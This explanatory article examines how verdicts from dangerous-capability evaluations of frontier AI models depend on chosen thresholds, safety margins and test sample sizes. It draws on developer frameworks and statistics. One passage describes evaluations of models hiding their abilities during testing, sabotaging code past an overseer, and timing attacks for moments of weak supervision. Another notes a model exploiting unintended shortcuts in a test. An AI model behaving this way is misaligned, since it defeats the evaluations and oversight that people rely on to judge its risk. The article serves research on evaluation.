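# How far dangerous-capability verdicts on AI models depend on the thresholds chosen

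## How a test score becomes a verdict

Companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, run dangerous-capability evaluations to test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, of its member developers' practice, these evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

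Developers run these evaluations to decide whether a model can be released with ordinary protections or needs stronger ones first. Many have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an independent evaluator's comparison of twelve such policies, finds that most describe dangerous levels of ability and check test results against them. A verdict can delay a release for weeks or allow it to proceed, so it matters how much the verdict depends on the model and how much on the threshold the developer chose.

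In biology, an evaluator might ask a model questions, some with images, about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and compare its score with that of medical professionals. Cybersecurity evaluators often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. For AI research, evaluators can use RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR, and score the model's solution to each task relative to a human expert's.

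Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three frontier developers to adopt a framework, between September 2023 and May 2024, and all three have since revised theirs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, defines thresholds in words for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, and lists the company's planned protections beside each. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High threshold, which calls for safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which calls for them during development too. OpenAI was still applying that version in September 2026, although Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) had reported in August that a rewrite was under way. Google DeepMind's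 *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, centres on Critical Capability Levels. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes a definition of these as levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The April 2026 version added a second set, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains a separate weapons assessment for each set.

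### From tolerable risk to safeguards

Reaching a verdict takes several steps, each of which involves a choice. The developer decides how much risk it will tolerate, describes in words the ability that would exceed that limit, picks a test for the ability and sets a threshold score. It then combines the results of several tests, reaches a finding and applies whatever safeguards the finding calls for.

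A company's thresholds depend on how much risk it will tolerate. OpenAI counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, and it acknowledges that this is a high bar. A company that also wanted to prevent attacks killing dozens would need lower thresholds at every later step. OpenAI's definition specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. The company commits to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its own leaders judge when the risk is small enough. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable as part of its assessment process.

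The next choice is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for a stronger response. Anthropic and OpenAI both worry about someone with basic technical training using a model to make a known kind of weapon. OpenAI sets its High threshold at "meaningful" help with known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic sets its threshold at significant help with weapons that have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The two thresholds are close, but a model could plausibly cross OpenAI's and not Anthropic's, for instance by giving meaningful help with a crude chemical agent that could not kill on a catastrophic scale.

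Then someone has to pick a test, and that choice can matter more than any number chosen later. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two results from biology. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. The findings are compatible, since writing a protocol is only part of making a virus. Still, a developer who relied on the written test would have strong evidence of danger, while one who relied on the laboratory trial might well have concluded that the model was below the threshold.

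The Frontier Model Forum describes several approaches to this step, which vary in effort. The least demanding is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. A more direct approach is to test for a "bottleneck", a skill whose absence stops most would-be attackers. The most demanding is to simulate a substantial part of the attack, with and without the model's help.

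Setting a test cutoff means translating the worded threshold into a number, which the Forum calls one of the most challenging parts of testing for bottlenecks. A common approach is to use human experts as the benchmark. If a novice with the model performs well below a PhD-level virologist, the evaluator concludes that the bottleneck is still there. The Forum points out that this works only if the risk stays acceptable until novices get close to expert level. If someone with two-thirds of an expert's skill could already do serious damage, the expert's score is too high a cutoff. Developers can also calibrate against realistic simulations where they have them, or ask specialists for a figure and add a margin for their uncertainty.

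With several tests, the developer also needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a model scores safely below the cutoff on one biology test and above it on two others. If an attacker needs all three skills, the missing one is enough to block the attack, and the developer can issue a pass verdict, a finding that the model is below the capability threshold. The Forum accepts that lacking a single bottleneck ability can be enough to show low risk. A developer who requires a low score on every test would fail the same model. The right rule depends on whether the experts identified the bottlenecks correctly, and the Forum warns that they may not have. A model that cannot think up a new biological threat might still help in some way that nobody tested.

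People make the final decision, using the scores as evidence. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that Google DeepMind's framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That leaves room for better tests, but it also means that outsiders often have no published cutoff they can vary to see whether the verdict changes.

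Companies also differ in what a verdict requires of them, and some must do more than others even where their thresholds are similar. If OpenAI finds that a model has reached High capability in biology, it must have security controls and protections against misuse in place before outside release. If it finds Critical capability, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. For its threshold on known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain protections that include classifiers to block dangerous requests, access controls and rewards for people who find ways around the protections. It separately lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, but does not commit to meeting that standard alone.

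### The rule for a single test

For one test, the step from score to pass verdict fits on a line:

score + safety margin < test cutoff

An evaluator judges the model to be below the threshold only if its score is below the threshold by a safety margin. A high score therefore counts against the model, unlike on ordinary benchmarks. The margin is needed because a measured score can understate what a model can do, either because of weak elicitation (too little effort to draw out its best performance) or because of chance in a small sample.

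Suppose a model scores 42% on a test with a cutoff of 50%. Adding a margin of 5 points to the score gives 47%, which is below the cutoff, so the model passes. Adding 10 points gives 52%, so it fails, even though the model, the test and the answers are the same. The verdict changes at a margin of 8 points, and the evaluator can't determine from the test itself whether to use 5 or 10.

Changing the cutoff can also change the verdict. With the margin held at 5, the model passes at any cutoff above 47%. A developer who had chosen 45% at the start, perhaps because a slightly different group of experts had taken the test, would have failed the model.

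A verdict is sensitive to a threshold when an evaluator could reasonably have chosen a different cutoff that would reverse it. A verdict can be sensitive to the margin and the scoring rule in the same way. A passing model's room to spare is the cutoff minus the margin minus the score. In the example with the 5-point margin, that is 3 points. A model that scored 12% on the same test would have 28 points to spare even with the larger margin, so it would fail only under a very different standard of what counts as dangerous.

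Whether a 3-point margin is too small depends on how the evaluator chose the 50% threshold. If the evaluator had good evidence that danger begins between 49% and 51%, the verdict would be firm. If 50% was a round number that specialists found acceptable, and they would have accepted 40% or 60% just as readily, the pass depends a good deal on the choice of threshold.

### Below, above and not ruled out

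A model can fail the rule without being above the capability threshold. The model in the example scores 42%, which is under the cutoff, but it fails because of the 10-point margin. The evaluator can say only that the test has not shown it to be safe. There are therefore three possible verdicts. A model is below the threshold when the evidence supports a rule-out claim, the statement that it does not have the dangerous capability. It is above the threshold when the evidence shows that it has the capability. Otherwise, the capability is not ruled out.

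A score above the cutoff often belongs in the middle category too, because most tests cover only part of the real danger. According to the Frontier Model Forum, when a model gets past every identified bottleneck, developers either add precautionary safeguards or run a more realistic test.

OpenAI gave all three verdicts on its Critical cybersecurity threshold in 2026. It had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, which is below Critical. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development. It tightened security, extended its monitoring of the model and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, it classified Astra as above the threshold in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later, it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections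 against misuse and unauthorised actions, described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

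OpenAI gave no numeric cutoff in either announcement, so outsiders can't check whether a different cutoff would have changed the decision. The wording is also open to interpretation. One route to Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the expert sessions OpenAI described involved a browser and an operating system. The evidence is strong, and calling the model Critical was the cautious reading, but someone who read "many" more strictly could have kept the verdict at "not ruled out" on the same results.

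### Why a worded threshold is hard to turn into a number

In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024), David Duvenaud, who worked on evaluations with a team at Anthropic, starts from the problem that failing a few tasks is weak evidence of what a model cannot do. It is easy to invent a task that would be terrifying if a model managed it, such as guessing someone's password from looking at them, but a model that fails may still be dangerous in many other ways.

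The set-up of a test can also make a task anywhere from trivial to impossible. One task in use at the time was to get people to believe something false. That is easy with a novice who trusts the model or does not much care about the answer, and can be very hard with an expert. To choose a cutoff, an evaluator would need to know which of these people a real attacker would have to fool. Duvenaud's team did not know this, and they were also not sure what the hard part of a real attack would be.

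The team had more trouble when they tried to combine skills into thresholds of the form "this much hacking ability, plus this much planning, plus this much social engineering". Duvenaud said this "became really a big mess", and the team felt they could not defend the results. After months of this, they built four new evaluations, which test whether a model can steer a person to a bad decision, slip sabotage into code, hide its abilities during testing, or let through bad behaviour it is supposed to catch. In the first two, an overseer checks the model's work for anything suspicious, as would happen in real use.

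Duvenaud's more general suggestion is to work backwards. The evaluator measures how often sabotage succeeds in single interactions, simulates a year of deployment with hundreds of thousands of them, and works out what rate per interaction would keep the year acceptably safe. As an illustration, if each of N interactions carries an independent chance p of successful sabotage, the chance of at least one success in the year is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or roughly N × p when that product is small. With 200,000 interactions, p has to stay below about 1 in 20 million to keep the year's risk under 1%, or below about 1 in 2 million to keep it under 10%.

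This is an improvement because it ties the cutoff to a stated level of risk instead of a number that feels about right. But the cutoff moves roughly tenfold when the tolerance does, so the initial choice of tolerance matters as much as before. A test with a few hundred trials cannot measure rates that low directly, so the evaluator has to extrapolate. Duvenaud himself said that the new evaluations did not settle exactly where thresholds should go. He also passed on a point from Holden Karnofsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that the hard part of a large attack is waiting for the right moment. The arithmetic above gives every interaction the same independent chance of success. A model able to wait for a badly supervised moment would succeed more often than its average suggests, and a cutoff based on that average would be too lenient.

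## Safety margins and early-warning thresholds

The model in the earlier example scored 42%, so it passed with a 5-point margin and failed with a 10-point one. To choose between those margins, an evaluator has to know what could make the 42% wrong. There are at least four possible errors, which differ in cause and size.

A test may understate a model's abilities if the evaluator does not draw them out fully. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) wanted tests to use techniques close to the best it knew of, including further training, software tools and carefully designed prompts, because someone who stole the model could use them too. It also pointed out that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can fail a test it is able to pass.

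The size of this error depends on who else will work on the model. Google DeepMind expects that others may put far more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than it puts into assessing them, so it wants its tests to be conservative. It makes an exception for automated AI research because no other group is likely to try much harder at that than Google DeepMind itself, so the company can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work. It therefore has reason to use a wider elicitation margin for weapons than for research.

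Developers test at intervals, so a model still in training may also become dangerous between tests. After release, a model can become more capable as users find better prompts and build better software around it. Anthropic allowed for such improvements by treating a model as dangerous if it could reach the dangerous level with extra work costing less than 1% of what its training cost. But it acknowledged that the effect of future techniques was hard to estimate.

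The remaining error is a danger that no test covers, which a wider margin cannot fix. If a model is poor at virology but good at designing chemical weapons, a virology test will not reveal the danger, however wide its margin. Google had a milder version of this problem in cybersecurity. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the company's first set of hacking challenges did not cover all seven of the attack patterns its researchers considered most important, so it had to build a second set that did.

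### Why the errors need separate estimates

Suppose the evaluator estimates that better elicitation would add 6 points to the score of 42%, progress before the next test would add 5, and improvements after release would add 4. Any one of these gains would leave the model below the 50% cutoff, but together they would bring it to 57%. A 10-point margin would therefore cover any one of the gains but not all three, which total 15 points.

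Adding up worst cases can overstate the risk, since they probably won't all happen to the same model. But the expected gains add up, because better prompts and a longer training run both raise the score. Only the uncertainty around each estimate partly cancels out.

Without any estimates, the evaluator can't tell whether a 10-point margin is too large or too small. An estimate from one test may also be of little use on another. On a test with 12 tasks, 10 points is about one task.

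Elicitation alone, even just letting the model try again, can raise a score by far more than 6 points. In its cybersecurity tests, Google gives a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the model has about a 10% chance of solving the challenge with 10 attempts and an 87% chance with 200. On 12 such challenges, the expected number solved would rise from about 1 to about 10, a far larger difference than a margin of 5 or 10 points would cover.

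This is an extreme case because every challenge has the same 1% chance. Extra attempts add nothing on challenges that a model always solves or never solves. A real attacker may also get fewer than 200 attempts, for example if the first few failures alert the target. The developer therefore has to measure the effect by running the same model on the same test with ordinary effort and then with much more. The difference between the two scores is a reasonable starting point for the elicitation part of the margin.

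### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy set its safety margin in "effective compute". The company was worried about training a model past a dangerous level before anyone had tested it, so it designed its tests to trigger early and aimed for a sixfold buffer.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Effective compute, as Anthropic defined it, is roughly the compute that training the model would have taken without any improvements in technique. If a new method halves the calculation needed to reach a given level of ability, a model trained with it on the same amount of compute has twice the effective compute. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through general measures of ability, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

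The company planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units. With a sixfold buffer, the alarm should go off at 100. In the worst case, a test at 99 units doesn't set off the alarm, and the next test comes at 396. That test sets it off while the model is still about a third below the dangerous level.

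That leaves a factor of about 1.5 for everything else. Anthropic wanted some room for training to continue during testing, but the same margin must also cover any shortfall in elicitation. If weak elicitation makes a model appear to have half its real effective compute, a model at 198 units looks like one at 99 and doesn't trigger the alarm. By the next test it has reached 792 units, well past the danger level. These factors multiply, so a fourfold testing interval and a twofold elicitation shortfall already require an eightfold buffer.

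Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, had a similar design with a longer interval. Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with an "adequate safety buffer". Compute growth between tests could have used up a sixfold buffer, leaving no room for any other error.

Developers must also convert a buffer in effective compute into a cutoff on an actual test. For autonomy, Anthropic planned to use tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple program that spreads itself across poorly protected computers. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing at least half the tasks would trigger the warning. Anthropic described the 50% cutoff as conservative and said it implemented the buffer, but did not show that a model scoring 50% would have one-sixth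 of the effective compute of a dangerous model. To show this, it would have needed scores from several models of different sizes and an estimate of the score a dangerous model would get.

The rule of one success in ten was a sensible allowance for elicitation. Anthropic reasoned that a developer could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher without great difficulty. But a model with exactly that rate fails all ten tries about 35% of the time. The policy listed five placeholder tasks, so the alarm needed three passes. If the model had a 10% success rate on all five, the alarm would fail to go off about 23% of the time. Chance in a small test could therefore use up part of the buffer that Anthropic had designed for elicitation.

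Effective compute measures general progress, but the threshold concerns a particular danger. A sixfold increase in effective compute might barely change a model's ability to help with a weapon, or it might take the model from useless to competent. The buffer therefore gives consistent protection only if danger rises steadily with general ability.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in later versions. Version 2.1, from March 2025, still used a fourfold jump in effective compute as one trigger for a full assessment, but lengthened the interval for improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation from three months to six. Instead of applying a fixed buffer, staff had to forecast informally whether further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next round. Under the current version, Anthropic sets out its assessments in Risk Reports and provides for external review. A forecast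 for a particular model can be more accurate than a fixed multiple but is harder for outsiders to check.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind still sets an explicit "alert threshold" below each Critical Capability Level, designed to give warning if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The threshold need not be a single score, since Google DeepMind may also draw on expert opinion and other evidence. If progress speeds up, it can test more often or move the threshold.

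Like alert thresholds, the company's Tracked Capability Levels lie below the critical levels, but they mark abilities that could themselves lead to significant harm. The ability marked by an alert threshold may be harmless, but it suggests that a dangerous one is close.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts assess how far it is from the critical level and draw up a response. At this stage, Google applies a second margin to account for the limits of its tests and of its ideas about how attacks might happen. If the experts cannot rule out that the model has reached the critical level, Google applies safeguards as though it might have. One margin therefore allows for progress between assessments and the other for errors in the assessment itself, which is better than using a single margin for both. Google does not publish the size of either.

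Google applied an alert threshold to Gemini 3 Pro, which it released in November 2025. The critical level in cybersecurity was enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google's main test was a set of 50 challenges in skills that attackers need, such as finding information about a target or staying hidden, and it concentrated on the 12 hardest. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of those 12, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and Google judged that it was above the alert threshold.

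The model found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11. Experts read the records and concluded that it could probably have solved both in the intended way, so Google counted them. Without them the score would have been 9, which would probably not have cancelled the alert, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached an alert threshold under the previous version of the framework.

The jump from 6 to 11, a gain of 42 percentage points in a single model generation, helps show how wide a margin for progress needs to be. If an evaluator had allowed 10 points for progress after testing Gemini 2.5, the next model would have exceeded the allowance by 32 points. A 42-point margin is hard to fit on a 12-task test, since a cutoff of 11 would put the early-warning line at 6.

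Only one hard challenge remained unsolved, so the test was nearly saturated and could no longer show how far the model was from danger. Google had expected this and built a harder set of 13 challenges, each a simulated attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of them from start to finish. Google concluded from these results, which it called preliminary, that the model was below the critical level.

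Zero out of 13 is much better evidence for a pass than 11 out of 12 would have been, and the newer test is closer to a real attack. But the test gives no credit for partial solutions, so a model that completes every stage except the last gets the same zero as one that fails at the first, even though a human attacker could supply the missing stage. Google also did not say how many of the 13 a model would have to solve to reach the critical level.

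Gemini 3.1 Pro, which followed in February 2026, also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies. By then several models in a row had reached an alert threshold in cybersecurity. If every new model reaches the alert threshold, the alert no longer helps to tell them apart, and the verdict depends almost entirely on the harder test that follows.

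### A mathematical model of late detection

Early-warning thresholds would matter even if developers tested continuously, because imperfect tests tend to find dangers late. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay mathematically. It places all dangers on one scale of severity, from 0 to 10 in its examples, and orders the tests by the level of danger each can detect. An AI system's estimated danger, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test detects something. The model assumes no false alarms, so a test for a danger beyond the system's ability always comes back negative.

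Under these assumptions the estimate can never be too high, and it will usually be too low. Let r(u) be the sensitivity of the tests at level u, and let y_t be the system's true level at time t. The chance that the estimate comes out no higher than some level y is then

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t.

This is the chance that every test between y and the true level misses. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the formula becomes exp(−k(y_t − y)), and the average underestimate levels off at 1/k for systems well up the scale. The estimate is then too low by half a point on average when k is 2, and by 2 points when k is 0.5.

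The delay follows from the same formula. The chance that the tests have detected a crossing is zero when a system has just reached a danger threshold y*, and grows as 1 − exp(−k(y_t − y*)) as the system moves further past it. In Bova and colleagues' first example, the threshold is 5 and danger rises by one point per period. Sensitive tests detect the crossing after half a period on average. Tests a quarter as sensitive take one and a half periods and have a just under 10% chance of missing it altogether.

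The delay gets worse if evaluators run out of tests for the higher levels. When sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the weaker set of tests misses the crossing 40% of the time. If the threshold is in that range, both sets miss it more than 80% of the time.

An early-warning threshold gives the tests more chances to detect something before the system becomes dangerous. If the developer sets it a distance m below the real threshold, the formula implies a chance of 1 − exp(−km) that the alarm has gone off by the time the system reaches the real one. For a 95% chance, m has to be about 3/k, so weaker tests need a wider margin. The sensitive tests need 1.5 points. The weaker ones need 6 points, which is more than the whole distance from zero to the threshold at 5, so no margin is wide enough to give them a 95% chance.

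A developer that put all its effort into tests near the threshold would see little sign of a trend until the danger was close, and might conclude that it had plenty of time. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the level of current systems and tests for more severe dangers.

Their numbers are illustrative. They found it hard to infer the sensitivity of real tests from published evaluations, so a developer could not simply look up k and calculate a margin. Real tests also produce false alarms, for example when a model has seen the answers in training or finds an unintended shortcut. A single scale of danger is another simplification, since a system can be good at hacking and poor at biology. But the basic result needs only modest assumptions. If tests miss dangerous capabilities more often than they falsely report them, the highest danger detected will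 be an underestimate.

### Wide margins and false alarms

The argument for a wide margin is that a missed danger usually does far more harm than a false alarm. If failing to detect that a model is over the threshold would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to raise the alarm whenever the chance that the model is over exceeds 1%. At a ratio of 9 to 1, that figure rises to 10%. The frameworks deal with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, so a high ratio is easy to defend, but with the wide margins it leads to, models that are in fact safe will often fail.

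Those false alarms can delay training. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic had to pause training after an alarm unless it already had the stronger protections in place. If its staff then found that the test had been too cautious, they had to build new tests and revise the policy, with the board's approval, before training could resume. False alarms can also keep useful abilities from people who need them. For example, Anthropic said it might have to restrict biology skills that could help with cancer research to a small group of vetted researchers.

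Frequent false alarms can also make a developer less likely to act on a real one. Bova and colleagues describe how a company facing a tight deadline might dismiss early warnings as false positives, then run further tests mainly to justify the dismissal. Under its current framework, Google DeepMind can update an alert threshold that a model has reached if the risk is still acceptable and the model is still distant from the critical level. This is reasonable if the old threshold was too low, but the company decides what counts as distant, and does so when an alert is already holding up a release.

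Google's weapons tests show how hard it can be to tell a false alarm from a real one. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in 2025, and Google could not at first rule out that it had reached the critical level too. After further analysis, the company concluded that it had not. Google then revised the framework to focus more directly on expected real-world harm, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under the new version.

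Yet Gemini 3 Pro was no weaker in biology. It did significantly better on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, with a notable gain over Deep Think on the part about cloning experiments, and its score on a virology troubleshooting test did not change significantly. Google had other evidence for its verdict, including expert sessions in which the model mostly saved time and rarely gave enough detail to act on, so the new threshold may well be better. Google also kept its protections for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, which limited the practical effect of the change.

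## How much testing it takes to rule a capability out

Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 challenges in Google's harder hacking set. But a model that could solve one in ten challenges of that kind would fail all 13 about a quarter of the time. To rule out a capability, an evaluator needs enough runs that a dangerous model would almost certainly succeed at least once.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the machine-learning conference ICML, uses a one-sided statistical test to assess the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The evaluator picks a limit, p0, for the model's true success rate, the share of runs it would complete if testing went on forever. The evaluator starts by assuming that the model is dangerous, with a true rate of p0 or more, and rejects that assumption only if a dangerous model would be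 unlikely to do as badly as this one did. By convention, "unlikely" means a chance of no more than 5%.

The evaluator can also run the same test by calculating an upper confidence bound, the highest true rate still reasonably compatible with the results, and clearing the model if that bound is below p0. If the true rate were above the 95% bound, a result this low would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that a cleared model is safe also depends on how likely it was to be dangerous before testing, so it need not be 95%.

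### When the model never succeeds

The arithmetic is simplest when every run fails. A model with a true rate of p fails a single run with probability 1 − p, and fails n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 runs without a success, the bound is 13.9%. It falls to just under 5% after 59 such runs and just under 1% after 299. For a limit of 0.1%, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 2,995 runs.

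The bound is approximately 3/n. Doctors call this the rule of three, and they face the same problem when no patient in a small trial has had a particular side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk. Under the rule of three, a limit one-fifth as high needs five times as many runs. In Duvenaud's example, sabotage had to succeed less than once in 20 million interactions, so an evaluator would need about 60 million clean runs.

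The conventional 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model is itself a chosen threshold. With a limit of 5%, an evaluator who accepts a 10% chance of clearing a model right at the limit needs 45 clean runs, while one who accepts only a 1% chance needs 90. A model with 50 clean runs would pass at 90% confidence but not at 95%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) instead bases the standard of evidence on the harm of missing a danger. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the evaluator initially considers harm rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. The evaluator then needs 915 clean runs to favour the lower rate strongly enough to justify release, about three times the 299 that the conventional test needs for a 1% limit.

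Tests of serious capabilities are often much smaller because each run is expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each failed to finish in 10 attempts. Zero successes in ten attempts gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the success rate, so a model that succeeds one time in four could plausibly fail all ten. AISI did not claim that these failures ruled the capability out, and they would have been weak evidence for that claim. Opus 4.6's average of 16 completed steps is a better indication of how far it was from finishing.

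Showing that a model has a capability takes far fewer runs than ruling it out. Three completions are enough to show that Mythos Preview could carry out the attack, although its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A month later, a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If the two versions had the same true rate, a gap at least that large would appear roughly a quarter of the time.

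### Safe models that fail the test

The 59-run test rarely clears a dangerous model, but it often fails to clear safe ones too. A model with a true success rate of 2% is well under a limit of 5%, but its chance of failing all 59 runs is only 0.98^59, or about 30%. In the other 70% of cases, it succeeds at least once and the evaluator cannot clear it. The test's statistical power for this model is therefore about 30%.

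An evaluator can increase a test's power by doing more runs and allowing a few successes. Each test in this table has a limit of 5% and at most a 5% chance of clearing a model at or above that limit.

| Runs | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 2% | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 55% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% | 96% |
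| 234 | 6 | 81% | 99% |

The evaluator needs about four times the minimum number of runs to have an 80% chance of clearing the 2% model. A developer that budgets for only 59 runs will often get a verdict of "not ruled out" on a model that is below the limit.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests of this kind and their power curves, then apply them to published evaluations. They find that several widely cited reports of a missing capability are statistically underpowered, with too little testing to rule the capability out at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

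Kaur examined eight public test suites, most of them sets of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. None had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 1% in one model to 0.5% in another, and the largest, with 2,100 prompts, had a 59% chance. Yet seven of the eight were large enough to show with 95% confidence that a single model's rate was at most 1%, if it gave no harmful answers in the test. Comparing two models is harder because both scores are uncertain. Kaur calculates that an evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. This is a problem for developers who clear a new model by comparing it with an older one they have judged safe.

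A similar problem arises in studies where people attempt a task with and without AI, such as the 153-participant laboratory trial that found no significant effect. A trial that is too small can miss a real effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect falls within bounds that the researchers set as acceptable beforehand. It also recommends a power of at least 95%. Because the default assumption in these studies is that there is no harmful effect, power is the chance of detecting one if it exists.

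### Stopping early

An evaluator can use fewer runs by checking the results as they come in. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares two possible true rates, for example a dangerous 5% and a safe 2%, and keeps a running ratio of how likely the results are under each rate.

The ratio starts at 1. A failed run is slightly more likely from the safe model, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. A success is more likely from the dangerous model, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. To limit the chance of clearing the dangerous model to 5%, with a power of about 80%, the evaluator clears the model if the ratio reaches 16 and stops without clearing it if the ratio falls to 0.21.

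With these settings, a model that never succeeds passes after 90 runs, and each success adds about 30 runs to that total. Two successes in the first ten runs end the test without a pass. A model with a true success rate of 2% needs fewer than 200 runs on average, compared with 234 in the fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential procedure uses up to 40% fewer runs on average when the capability is truly absent.

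*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which discusses Wald's test for automated driving, explains that the safe rate and the dangerous rate should both be more conservative than the acceptable threshold. If an evaluator with a limit of 5% set the safe rate at 5% and the dangerous rate at 8%, a model with a true rate of 6% would often pass despite being over the limit.

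Repeatedly extending an ordinary test raises its error rate, so it can't replace a sequential test. Suppose an evaluator plans 59 runs with no successes allowed, sees one, and continues to 93 runs, where one is allowed. After a second success, the evaluator continues to 124 runs, where two are allowed. Each test alone has an error rate of about 5%, but a model right at the limit now has three chances to pass and will do so about 9% of the time.

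Some newer methods give a bound that stays valid no matter when the evaluator stops. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives one for the chance that the next run will reveal a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. Good's classic 1953 estimate of this chance is the share of runs that showed a kind of failure seen only once. If testers see five kinds of failure in 100 runs, each only once, the estimate is 5%. On records of real coding agents, Li and colleagues' bound was tighter than simpler ones based on Good's estimate, even though developers can check it after every run.

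*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from AISI that stops testing once the estimated score is precise enough. In nine trial settings, it would have cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs with little change in the score. Savings are unlikely to be that large when the aim is to rule a capability out. The lowest-scoring setting had a success rate of about 5%, and the target precision was 2.5 percentage points either way, which is too coarse to show that a rate is below 1%. To reduce the risk of stopping before a rare success appears, the software samples more cautiously when the estimated rate is under 1%.

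### Testing many capabilities

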